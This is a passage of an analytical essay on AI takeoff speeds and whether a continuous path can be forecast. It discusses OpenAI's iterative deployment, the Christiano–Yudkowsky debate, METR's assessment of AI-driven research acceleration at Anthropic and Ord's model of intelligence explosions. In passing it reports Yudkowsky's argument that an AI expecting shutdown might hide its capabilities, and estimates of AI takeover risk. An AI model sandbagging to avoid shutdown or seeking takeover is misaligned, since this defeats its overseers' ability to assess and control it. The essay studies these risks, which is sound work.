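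OpenAI then contrasts two worlds. In a "discontinuous world", developers can only practise for the AGI moment, so they treat present systems with far more caution than those systems seem to warrant. OpenAI's example is GPT-2, a 2019 language model that it at first withheld for fear of malicious use. In a "continuous world", developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one, so they should release systems step by step, which OpenAI calls iterative deployment. People who expected a jump to AGI saw the release of ChatGPT as a setback for safety, while those who expected steady progress saw it as a chance to learn.

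This reasoning goes from premise 1 to premise 3 and then to premise 5: systems improve by small steps, so lessons carry over from each to the next, and developers can correct their mistakes as they go. OpenAI qualifies the middle step, writing that lessons from earlier models or different training methods are "useful but not definitive for future ...". Developers most need to know whether old lessons still hold when the training method changes, and OpenAI was adopting a new method at the time, with its reasoning models.

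In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) calls the worry about GPT-2 misplaced in retrospect, though he credits it with leading OpenAI to iterative deployment. But GPT-2 was a weak model, so its harmless release gives little information about how much caution a strong one needs. OpenAI allows that if a future model's risks become unacceptable, it may test the model only in secure settings, limit it to trusted users, or release things the AI has made without releasing the AI. These precautions would also reduce how much the wider public could learn before the next system arrived.

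On the same page, OpenAI says that the exact form of the world after AGI is hard to predict, and that it will probably be "more different from today’s world than today’s is from the 1500s". It expects AGI's transformative impact to begin within a few years.

A continuous path can still lead to a future that no one could have forecast at the start. The path from the sixteenth century to the present was fairly continuous. Each generation grew up among people who remembered the last one, and most people could guess roughly what the next decade of their lives would hold. Knowledge of each stage helped people with the next. But a well-informed merchant in 1525 could not have forecast antibiotics, universal suffrage or air travel, let alone planned for them.

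OpenAI describes its method as moving forward in incremental steps "instead of working backward from hypothetical end states", and it doesn't claim to know what the end state will be. The page therefore supports planning for the next system and then revising the plan. It offers almost no support for a forecast of the world after AGI, and not much for premise 4, since it also lists social disruption, rising inequality and the spread of authoritarian power among the dangers.

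### MIRI's objection about pace

MIRI published *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”* on 31 March 2025, in a series whose contributors speak only for themselves. The response describes OpenAI's position on the pace of AGI development as confusing and considers two possible meanings of "continuous".

One sense was the usual one among forecasters, that progress follows past trends. The author thought this fit oddly with the comparison to the 1500s, because change on that scale would depend on new processes, such as recursive self-improvement, that a simple extrapolation leaves out. The author added that being able to predict the future doesn't make people safer "if the thing you can predict is that the situation will be insane".

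Alternatively, OpenAI might have used "continuous" to mean "slow and gradual", a common misreading. That would explain why it considers a continuous world more manageable. But the author accused OpenAI of contradicting itself by describing the transition as gradual and manageable while also expecting it to transform the whole world in a few years.

The charge of contradiction goes a little too far. OpenAI predicts that the transformation will start within a few years but gives no date for its completion, whereas MIRI treats centuries of change as happening within those few years. OpenAI also defines its continuous world by the size of the steps, which doesn't limit how fast they come.

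But anyone who makes this defence accepts the main objection. If "continuous" describes only the size of the steps, developers may not have time to learn from one system before they build the next. OpenAI's case for iterative deployment depends on their having that time, but the page doesn't include an estimate of how much they will have. Readers can't tell whether the company expects a change as large as the one since the 1500s to take five years or fifty, which would call for very different plans.

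A continuous takeoff can even leave less time for safety research than some people expect. They hope that AI will become good enough to solve the remaining safety problems before anyone puts powerful AI to wide use. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) argues against relying on this, because without a single AGI moment there will be no clear gap between the arrival of AI that can do expert-level research on its own and the large-scale use of powerful AI agents. Companies will already be deploying the agents when the automated researchers start work.

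### Making the time

By 2026, OpenAI's leaders were writing that people would have to secure time. In April, Altman wrote that society has to contend with each successive level of AI capability and find the best way forward, and that this "requires time". He still favoured iterative deployment, but he expected AI's emergent behaviours, which nobody designs, to become increasingly hard to predict. If he is right, premise 3 will become less reliable as AI advances.

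Pachocki wrote more bluntly in September that he expected the systems of the next few years to bring "further capability jumps of equal or larger magnitude" than those since 2023, and increasingly to drive their own development. He may not have meant jumps in the sense of premise 1, because he also wrote that AI keeps becoming more intelligent over several years as developers train it on larger computers. Either way, he worried that nobody was prepared for the consequences. Large training runs sometimes surprised OpenAI's own researchers, and it was becoming harder to tell exactly how capable a system was. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until developers shared safety standards.

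On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Landymore (2026) in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, Altman added that the limits could rise as people became more capable and gained confidence in safety measures. The proposal would in effect delay each stage until people had dealt with the previous one.

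Someone who argues this way can no longer treat premise 5 as a fact about how AI develops. People will have time to correct their mistakes only if rival companies and governments agree to create that time, and reaching such an agreement is itself a difficult plan that has to succeed early. The first steps have been small. Landymore reports that on the same day Dario Amodei, the chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, called for a "speed limit" on AI development and delayed the start of training for the company's next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones, which is long enough for engineers to run many tests but too short for most legislatures to schedule a debate.

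## Whether AI capability will go on rising without a jump

The argument for planning starts from the claims that AI capability rises without large jumps (premise 1) and that weaker systems change the world before stronger ones arrive (premise 2). Christiano's defence of both claims and Yudkowsky's attack on them are the best known. Since they debated the question in 2021, AI has begun to do a good deal of AI research, which provides some evidence that was not available to them.

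### Why a slightly worse version should come first

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) relied on the two claims described earlier, that a slightly worse AI is easier to build and that it would have nearly as large an effect. He applied the second claim to military power as well as economic growth.

Together these claims make a jump unlikely. Suppose a future AI could do work worth $10 trillion a year, and a somewhat worse one could do work worth $8 trillion. Somebody will want to build the worse one as soon as they can, so the better one will add only $2 trillion a year when it arrives. The same reasoning applies to the $8 trillion system and its predecessor, and so on back to systems that already exist.

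The argument for smooth progress holds only if enough people are looking for improvements. In his debate with Christiano, Yudkowsky repeatedly cited AlphaGo, a program that was suddenly far better at the board game Go than earlier ones. Christiano replied that there hadn't been enough interest in AI for anyone to make the smaller improvements in between. He expected far fewer leaps like AlphaGo once investors were putting trillions of dollars into AI.

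Yudkowsky's main counterexample was human evolution. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary of the debate, explains that the number of neurons roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees, and again between chimpanzees and humans. Chimpanzees were only somewhat cleverer than monkeys, but humans went on to develop mathematics, spaceships and nuclear weapons. The change from chimpanzee to human took about seven million years, out of some 500 million years of animal evolution. If AI research, which began in the mid-1950s, followed the same proportions, it would go from chimpanzee level to human level in about a year. The summary admits that the comparison is very forced. But an AI at chimpanzee level probably couldn't double world output, so if AI followed this pattern, the economy would change little before human-level AI arrived.

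Christiano conceded that the example was awkward for him. He answered that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees mainly for making technology, doing science or accumulating culture. Simple changes might therefore have made them much better at these things, but there was little selection pressure for those changes earlier. The summary compares this to a company that designs great products for years without a sales department, then opens one and sees sales go from nearly nothing to millions overnight. AI developers want their systems to be useful, so they are unlikely to miss such an easy improvement for long.

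Yudkowsky replied that evolution selected humans for chipping hand-axes and outwitting one another, yet the resulting brain was general enough to build nuclear plants. He granted that the path would look at least somewhat different when developers aim for generality. But he saw no good reason to assume that an AI with most of the generality and a tenth of the practical impact would come first.

Even people searching hard can overlook a simple improvement. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) reports the AI researcher Sholto Douglas's view that someone could have invented the transformer, the design behind most current language models, two years before the 2017 paper that introduced it. Many researchers already knew its central idea. If Douglas is right, a busy field missed one of the most valuable improvements in the history of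 AI for two years. Given Christiano's answer to the chimpanzee example, a delay of millions of years is very unlikely, but a delay of a year or two could still matter a great deal in a fast takeoff.

### Thresholds, missing ingredients and flat output

Yudkowsky also argued that people can experience a change as a shock and still fit a smooth curve to it afterwards. The summary illustrates this with an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. The rise from 5 to 15 results in a minor paper, while the rise from 66 to 200 changes society completely, although the rate of progress is the same.

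In comments on the summary, Barnett pointed out that OpenAI's GPT models had mostly kept to an existing trend on one standard test of how well a model predicts text. The writer Gwern answered that nobody could have told from the trend which score would make a model useful. On a related scale where lower is better, Gwern described a model at 0.95 as a laughable toy, one at 0.90 as largely useless and one at 0.80 as useful. Christiano found this objection unfair. He was willing to predict jobs, revenue or any benchmark that people were already measuring, and he invited anyone who thought these were the wrong measures to propose others.

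His offer is reasonable for anything that people measure regularly. But nobody has long-running scores for some of the abilities that matter most to planners, such as deceiving an operator or designing a new kind of weapon, and a smooth trend in text prediction doesn't show at what point those abilities begin.

A jump could also come from discovering a missing ingredient. Yudkowsky argued that the Wright brothers succeeded by building the first aeroplane that could fly at all, not by giving an earlier failed one four times the wingspan. Similarly, he expected the first transformative AI to follow a discovery about how to make machines truly intelligent, rather than to be a larger GPT-3.

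Progress in mathematics since then has been fast, but it has passed through intermediate stages. Patel recalls that in 2023 a model couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and that in 2024 models could barely solve problems from high-school competitions. In 2025 AI won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In 2026 it solved open problems that few people had attempted, and then a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Reasoning models, arguably a new type of model, arrived partway through this sequence without causing a single jump from no ability to high ability. This supports premise 1, but it also shows that continuous progress can be quick, since AI went from unreliable addition to solving a Millennium Prize problem in only three years.

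Yudkowsky's remaining objection was to premise 2. Christiano expected AI to raise output long before superintelligence, for example by driving cars. Yudkowsky answered that governments can delay self-driving cars for years, but a dangerous AI could act without a licence. An AI that expected people to switch it off might also pretend to be less capable than it was. World output could then stay on its old trend until superintelligence arrived, even if AI's underlying abilities improved smoothly.

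World output is still growing by only a few per cent a year, as he expected, although AI can now solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. In Patel (2026), *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, even someone who expects superintelligence by 2030 describes current AI as worse than people at almost everything. Patel estimates that information technology makes up 1% of the economy, and that the well-defined coding tasks AI does best make up a small fraction of that.

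Flat output isn't strong evidence for Yudkowsky, however, because Christiano would also have expected ordinary growth until AI could do much more of the economy's work. Growth figures can't easily separate their views, since Yudkowsky also predicted steady growth until everyone suddenly dies. They did eventually bet on whether AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by about 2025, which Yudkowsky thought somewhat more likely than Christiano did. The gold medal therefore counts slightly in Yudkowsky's favour, though it shows that progress was fast rather than that it jumped.

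### Jumps in past technology and in 2026

AI Impacts studied how often technologies jump by applying Grace's test to nearly forty historical trends, such as the size of ships and the power of explosives. The test measures a jump by how many years the same progress would have taken at the past rate. Ten events, including the first nuclear weapons, were clearly worth more than a century of earlier progress, and another 53 produced smaller or less certain jumps. The researchers looked for trends in which they suspected a jump, so jumps are probably rarer in technology as a whole.

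The clearest candidate for a recent jump in AI is far smaller. Anthropic tracks its models with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. *Over eight months of progress in two* reports that the scores rose in a straight line until Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. That model scored about 161, up from about 153 for Claude Opus 4.6 two months earlier. At the previous rate, that gain would have taken roughly six months.

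The size of the change depends heavily on where one places the bend in the line. If the bend comes at Opus 4.5, growth rises from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, a little less than double. If it comes at Opus 4.6, growth rises from 15.7 to 67.4, more than four times as fast, but this estimate rests on very little data after the bend. A commenter on *Over eight months of progress in two* replied that the next model, Opus 4.7, had continued the old trend. The commenter suspected that Mythos was larger than earlier models, in which case training at a new size would have produced a one-off gain.

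A jump of four to six months would hardly show up in AI Impacts' study, but it may still be large for people who have to respond to AI. The company in the earlier example, which needs six months to find and repair each model's faults, could lose most of that time in one release.

### What METR found inside Anthropic

Data from later models helped settle whether Mythos was a single step or the start of faster progress. The fullest evidence comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI systems. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores,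 training compute, headcount and the use of AI.

The assessors wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any acceleration came from AI. They compared the growth of Anthropic's index since October 2025 with its growth between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny gives these figures:

| Analysis | Growth since October 2025, compared with before |
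|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval for that estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The assessors concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, though closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't have surprised them. They suggested that the result across all developers may have been lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to the tests than its rivals do.

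This acceleration is a change of slope rather than a jump. If an index that used to rise by 15 points a year starts to rise by 29, each month adds about two and a half points instead of one and a quarter, and no single model has to be far ahead of the last. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that capability jumped once, at Mythos, and that the pace did not otherwise change. The scores of Anthropic's unreleased models rule that out. Progress inside the company was therefore smoother and faster than it looked from outside.

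AI seems to have caused most of the current acceleration. The assessors guessed its share was about 80%, though they thought other factors had probably mattered in late 2025. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the assessors confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute. They also found that AI could not yet make very significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, but Anthropic's researchers had seen "signs of life" that suggested it might soon.

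Readers can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR disclosed that the company had removed most of the evidence its staff found most informative. Also, the index covers tasks that a computer can grade, and how much faster models are improving at messier work is uncertain. Anthropic's tests are becoming too easy to tell its best models apart. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published the same month, reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure in public models too.

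Smooth progress can also make it hard to notice when AI has passed an important threshold. Anthropic has promised to treat "dramatic acceleration" as a warning sign. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR's staff agreed with the company that its models of 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe. But they thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold, even though nobody had seen a sudden change.

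### How much faster researchers must be working

Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling the speed of researchers. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much more by working backwards from METR's result. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the removed evidence.

Cotra starts from the fact that AI improves through better software and more training compute. If compute grows no faster than before, software has to account for the whole acceleration. If software used to contribute half of all progress, it must now improve three times as fast for total progress to double, because half a unit from compute plus one and a half from software makes two. If software used to contribute two-thirds, it must improve two and a half times as fast. Allowing for uncertainty about the acceleration itself, she settles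 on a software speedup of two to three times.

Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, the pace of software progress rises with the square root of the labour, so researchers must work four to nine times as fast to make software improve two to three times as fast. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra guesses that researchers today would need to work about ten times as fast. Anthropic's staff informally estimate about twelve times.

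Cotra emphasises that this could compound quickly, since each better model would make researchers faster still. A naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz estimates that events are several months ahead of AI 2027, a 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues in which AI takes over AI research during 2027.

By the same numbers, a tenfold speed-up in labour only doubles the pace of progress, which shows how strongly other things hold research back. In Cotra's simple model, doubling the pace again, to four times the original, would require software to improve five and a half to seven times as fast as it originally did. Researchers would then have to work roughly 30 to 50 times as fast as they did without AI, and faster still if ideas become harder to find. That may be possible if AI takes over whole projects, but it is a much larger step than the one Anthropic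 has taken.

### When a feedback loop explodes

Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about what such a loop would do. Christiano expected growth to speed up gradually, because he thought AI that is mediocre at improving itself would come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky replied that a tiny change in input can make an enormous difference to output, as it does in a nuclear reaction. If each neutron produces 0.999 new neutrons on average, the reaction dies out, but if each produces 1.001, it grows without limit. He also thought the mediocre AI might come only a month or less before the great one.

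The neutron example depends on how quickly one generation follows another. A reaction that multiplies by 1.001 each generation grows by only about 10% in 100 generations, but more than 20,000-fold in 10,000. In a bomb, a generation lasts a tiny fraction of a second. If a generation lasted a month, as it might when developers train a new model, 10,000 of them would take more than 800 years.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) builds a mathematical model around this "generation time". In many earlier models, AI improves continuously, and its capability, *A*, grows at a rate proportional to *A*ʳ. If *r* is 1, growth is exponential. If *r* is even slightly above 1, *A* becomes infinite at a definite date, as world output did in the earlier example of ever-shorter doublings.

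Ord objects that AI doesn't improve continuously. Somebody has to design, train and test each system before it can help build the next, so capability rises in steps. A finite number of finite steps can never add up to infinity, however quickly the steps grow. For capability to reach infinity by some fixed date, infinitely many generations must fit before that date, so the time each one takes must shrink towards zero, and fast enough to keep the total finite. If the generations take 1 year, 1/2 a year, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total grows without limit, but if each takes half as long as the one before, as in the earlier illustration of Good's argument, the total stays finite.

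From this Ord proves that capability explodes under exactly two conditions: the generation times must add up to a finite total, and the gains must add up to an infinite one. Neither can make up for the other, as these cases show:

| Length of the *n*th generation | Gain in each generation | Does capability explode? |
|---|---|---|
| Always the same | Any finite amount, however large | No |
| 1/*n* | *A* is multiplied by 2ᴬ | No |
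| 1/*n*¹·⁰¹ | 1/*n* | Yes |
| 1/2ⁿ | 1 | Yes |

A real loop would almost certainly reach a minimum generation time. In Ord's examples, redesigning the software around a model takes seconds, improving the first stage of training takes months, and replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades. The quickest loops change only a small part of what makes an AI good at research, so they would probably run out of improvements soon unless the slower ones also advanced.

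Growth without an explosion can still be very fast. A developer might need six months to build a new generation, with each generation 50% better than the last and taking 10% less time to build, down to a minimum of one month. At first, capability would grow a little more than twofold a year. After 17 generations, or about four years, the build time would reach its minimum, and capability would then grow about 130-fold a year. The curve would never become vertical, but governments would be unable to keep up. Ord expects roughly this pattern: human-speed growth, a period of acceleration, fast exponential growth at machine speed, and finally a plateau.

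Even a simple tenfold speed-up would produce a decade of progress each year. If companies kept releasing models on the same schedule, the steps between releases would also be larger. Ord warns that society could then lose the chance to learn from systems of intermediate power. Premise 1 might hold inside a company, where engineers see every version, even if the public sees only large jumps.

Ord's model also limits what anyone can conclude from METR's result. Whether a loop explodes depends on its whole future, so no measurement over a year or two can show that an explosion has begun or rule one out. Whether progress looks steady or exponential also depends on the scale used. Chess programs have improved at a roughly steady rate on the chess rating scale, but exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent. Ord suggests that governments could require AI companies to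 report their generation times, which would show more directly how the loop is changing.

### Patel and the sceptics

Patel used to think superintelligence was most of a decade away. In November 2026 he wrote in *The avalanche that hit math* that AI might match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, or even a couple of months. He expected AI to be at least as good as the best experts in every field soon after that, and by 2030.

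Besides METR's assessment, he cites data from the companies. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Over the summer, the top 10% of AI users among OpenAI's researchers increased their use of coding agents from about $1,000 worth a day to more than $7,000. These figures show that researchers rely much more on AI, but they don't measure how much more the researchers discover.

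Patel's main argument is an analogy with mathematics. AI has done best at well-defined problems whose answers a computer can check, where it can try an enormous number of ideas and combine methods from different fields. He thinks AI research suits this approach even better. Mathematicians want to understand concepts as well as settle conjectures, whereas AI companies mostly want to know whether a change improves a model, which they can test by experiment. He quotes Ord's observation that AI shows very little sign of asking powerful questions or opening new fields of mathematics, but replies that it solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to do either.

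The researcher Cindy Wu objected that the hard part is deciding what to measure. A system that optimises a poor measure will learn to exploit it, and somebody has to gather the data for a better one. In *Responding to objections*, Patel answers that AI research already has good measures, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. He adds that methods invented for one purpose often work for others. Researchers developed the transformer for translation, but it also works well for writing and making images.

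His reply is convincing about the next model's scores but weaker about general ability. Ord points out that much recent progress has come from training on tasks with checkable answers, and that performance may level off on tasks without them. Patel says that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't edit his videos. He expects a year of automated research to bring as much progress as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6, which made models far more general. But if that much progress again leaves large gaps, AI could be superhuman at research for some time before it could do most other work.

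The writer Ramez Naam and the AI researcher Nathan Lambert expect bottlenecks and losses to prevent a fast takeoff. For example, if AI does four-fifths of the work in a project instantly but the rest takes as long as before, this bottleneck limits the project to five times its original speed. Diminishing gains could also limit the speed-up. If one generation of AI speeds up research by 50%, the next by a further 25%, the next by 12.5% and so on, research stays below two and a half times its original speed.

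Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's assessors looked for bottlenecks of this kind at Anthropic and found none that would obviously prevent further acceleration over the next year. That counts against the sceptics in the short run, but Anthropic removed details of the bottlenecks from the published assessment. A feedback loop can also speed up progress for a year before it reaches a limit, such as the time needed to build chip factories.

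Ege Erdil, who has also modelled how AI could affect economic growth, puts the chance of an explosion before 2029 at about 20%. Patel's forecast has a later deadline and doesn't strictly require an explosion, so the two disagree less than their conclusions suggest. A government would still have to prepare for a 20% chance of an explosion within about two years.

### Christiano's estimate in November 2026

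Christiano now expects very powerful AI sooner than most of the sceptics do. He heads the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and recently joined OpenAI's board. Speaking for himself in Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers don't slow down. He meant systems that are so much better than people at almost everything that people would have very little chance of controlling them, and that would be powerful enough to overthrow the government.

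That is an estimate of what AI will be able to do, and he thinks an actual takeover is less likely. He put the risk of a takeover over the next year closer to 10% than to 1%, and well above 10% if developers went ahead without precautions that slowed them down. He wants AI companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft.

Christiano's forecast of an early date doesn't refute his 2018 argument for a slow takeoff. That argument concerned what would come before the most powerful AI, and it could hold whether that AI arrived in 2027 or 2060. In the interview, he described an intelligence explosion as a process during which people would at some point lose control, which is compatible with many small steps taken very quickly. His estimate doesn't show whether he still expects the steps to be small.

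It may not fit Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff, under which world output must double over four years before it first doubles in one. At growth of about 3% a year, output rises by about 13% in four years. If superintelligence arrived in 2027 and doubled output within a year or so, there would have been no four-year doubling first, and the takeoff would be fast by that definition. The takeoff could still count as slow if superintelligence took several years to affect factories, power stations and transport, and output grew by about 19% a year in the meantime. But then the strongest systems would arrive before weaker ones had transformed the economy, the opposite of what he predicted in 2018.

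## Whether a smooth path can be forecast

AI capability has so far risen without a large jump, although the rise has become steeper. A path can be smooth without being predictable, so the small steps in premise 1 don't imply premise 3, which requires that knowledge of each stage be a good guide to the next.

### How small steps and small errors add up

The blog Astral Codex Ten compares Davidson's simulated takeoff to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous because points a millimetre apart are at almost the same height, but is still very steep. In a takeoff, continuity guarantees only that AI capabilities change little over a short enough time. It doesn't determine how short that time must be, or how far ahead anyone can forecast.

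Small steps can add up to a very different world. OpenAI expects this, and compares the coming change to all the change since the 1500s. If forecasters at each stage correctly foresee 95% of what matters about the next stage, and their mistakes carry over into every later forecast, less than half of the picture is still right after 14 stages, and only about a tenth after 45. A chain of forecasts can therefore soon become useless even if each one is excellent. This calculation makes the harsh assumption that nobody ever corrects a mistake, which matters most to someone trying to forecast the whole path from the start.

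A smooth curve can also magnify a small error. Let AI capability after *t* years be 1/(*T* − *t*), where *T* is the time at which the curve becomes vertical. This is the same shape as the earlier path of world output with ever-shorter doublings. One forecaster thinks *T* is 10 years and another thinks it is 11:

| Year | Capability if *T* = 10 | Capability if *T* = 11 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 1.1 |
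| 5 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 1.2 |
| 9 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 9.9 | 10.00 | 0.91 | 11 |

The forecasters differ by 10% today, which measurement error could easily hide. They differ by 20% in year 5, by a factor of 2 in year 9 and by a factor of 11 in year 9.9. Neither expects a jump.

This is an illustration, not a model of AI. It assumes that a single number can describe capability and that growth keeps accelerating in this way, which no real system could sustain right up to year 10. The result depends mostly on the shape of the curve. If capability grew by a fixed percentage each year and the forecasters agreed on that percentage, a 10% disagreement today would still be 10% in a century.

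The two forecasters also agree more than the table suggests. The second curve is the first one shifted a year later, so their dates for AI reaching any given level are always exactly a year apart. Someone whose plan depends on levels rather than dates would lose little by listening to the wrong forecaster. Sarma and colleagues recommend this kind of plan, in which governments reconsider their assumptions when, for example, AI can complete software projects that take several weeks by itself. But such a plan needs time between the levels, and if *T* is 10, capability takes nine years to rise from 0.1 to 1 and then less than a year to rise from 1 to 10.

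Forecasters face a similar difficulty with real data. METR's "time horizon", a common measure of AI progress, is the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model can complete at a given success rate. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, explain that people disagree strongly about how far the trend in time horizons will bend upwards from a steady exponential as developers use more computing power and better algorithms. As a result, they can make vastly different predictions from the same past scores. It is also unclear what time horizon would allow AI to replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite one would.

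Some features of a path may be easier to forecast than its dates. Davidson's simulation has sixteen main parameters and about fifty others, each at best an educated guess. When Astral Codex Ten tried changing them, the date of AGI changed easily, but most settings still produced a period of very rapid acceleration. Removing it took fairly extreme assumptions, such as that extra researchers hardly speed up research. A forecaster who trusted the simulation could therefore be fairly confident of an acceleration without knowing which decade it would come in. That confidence depends on the simulation's structure being right, which changing the parameters can't test.

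### A horizon that moves with the observer

The pace of change also affects how far ahead people can see. If they can foresee 20 years of change at the old pace, and everything starts to change ten times faster, they can see only two years ahead, because 20 years' worth of change now takes two. This example assumes that the amount of change limits foresight rather than the passage of time, that change can be treated as a single quantity, and that forecasters get no better.

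If the pace keeps rising, the limit of foresight keeps drawing closer. In the next table, the pace doubles every year, and people can always foresee 20 old-style years of change:

| Year | Pace of change (old pace = 1) | Years of foresight | Limit of foresight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.9 | Year 3.9 |
| 1 | 2 | 3.0 | Year 4.0 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.2 | Year 4.2 |
| 3 | 8 | 1.5 | Year 4.5 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.9 | Year 4.9 |

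People in this world never reach the limit, because it is always somewhat further on. But in the first year the limit moves forward by little more than a month, so they end the year almost eleven months closer to it.

Vinge placed his prediction horizon at a particular event, the creation of superhuman minds. In a continuous takeoff, the horizon may instead move with the observer. Alexander Chislenko, commenting on Vinge's idea in 1998, proposed a "Concept Horizon" in place of the singularity. He preferred the term because it refers to an observer, allows many points of entry and has an "ever-elusive position". He doubted that development would speed up infinitely or break with the past at any single point. He also thought that the horizon lay at different distances for different people. Most people had already lost track of where technology was going, he wrote, while large research groups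 might build increasingly accurate models of it. Hanson's "fog of possibilities", from the same discussion, also has no sharp edge.

A moving horizon is a less absolute limit than a wall, but it can still make a plan fail if the plan takes a long time to carry out. Suppose a government needs three years to draft a law, pass it and set up an agency to enforce it. In the table, a law begun in year 0 takes effect in year 3, just inside the range its drafters could foresee. If the same government, no slower or less competent than before, begins a law in year 2, it takes effect in year 5, well beyond what anyone could foresee when work started.

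Defenders of premise 3 can reply that forecasters needn't predict the whole path at once, because they can correct their estimates at each stage. Mistakes then needn't carry over, and better AI may help forecasters predict further ahead. If their foresight improves as quickly as the pace of change rises, they will still be able to forecast as far ahead as they can now. That depends on how good they are and how quickly they learn.

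### How forecasts of AGI have fared

Nobody can yet say how accurate AGI forecasts are, because none has been resolved under a definition that everyone accepts. In their review of the field, Sarma and colleagues describe its methods as immature. Forecasters lack resolved predictions to calibrate against, and few outsiders have checked the most influential models. The tests used to track progress often become too easy within two years. Predictions can also change what they predict, for example by attracting investment.

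The wording of a question can affect a forecast more than the evidence does. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. When the question was about the full automation of labour instead, the median was 2116. These dates were 13 and 48 years earlier, respectively, than in the previous year's survey.

An older study of AI predictions found that people tended to put AGI 15 to 25 years away, no matter when they were asked. Sarma and colleagues call this "moving horizon" bias, but warn that the study used little data. (Chislenko uses "horizon" differently, to mean how far ahead forecasters can see.) Metaculus forecasts have broken this pattern. In 2020 the median date for AGI was about 2070, fifty years away, and by early 2026 it was about 2033, seven years away. But Metaculus sets a lower bar for AGI than many definitions do.

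Expert panels still fit the old pattern. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May of that year in which participants estimated the year when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, assuming this happens before 2100. The median expert chose 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. "Superforecasters", who have exceptional forecasting records, chose 2047. Some leaders of AI companies expect AGI within one to four years.

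Definitions explain part of this gap. The panel counts a system as AGI only if, in every mainly non-physical occupation, it beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of a human worker. Company leaders often use a less demanding definition. They also see models before the public does, and they profit when investors expect rapid progress. But definitions and information can't explain the whole gap. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training in the same organisation often reach very different conclusions from the same data.

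Short-term forecasts offer a partial test of who is closer to the truth. The same panel forecast the length of software task that AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and every group's median forecast was between 3 and 4 hours. Three days before the survey closed, METR published a score of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos. Less than three weeks after the survey opened, the published record had reached the range forecast for the end of the year, eight months away.

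In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared a wider set of forecasts with eighteen months of results. He found that superforecasters and the general public had expected far too little progress. Superforecasters thought, for example, that OpenAI and Anthropic would together be earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed $100 billion by July. AI experts did better but also expected progress to be slower than it was. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, as what they expected within six months usually took six to eighteen.

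The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than a thousand AI researchers was that AI would solve an open problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated, computer-checked solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, about 28 years earlier than that forecast. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. He had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights.

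Todd's account of his own mistakes shows how hard it can be to extrapolate even a smooth trend. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last or fall back to the earlier rate. He often forecast a rate halfway between the two, but progress continued at the faster rate. He also misread test scores that start near zero. If a score has doubled from 2% to 4%, steady progress may later take it from 10% to 20%, but he tended to expect 12%.

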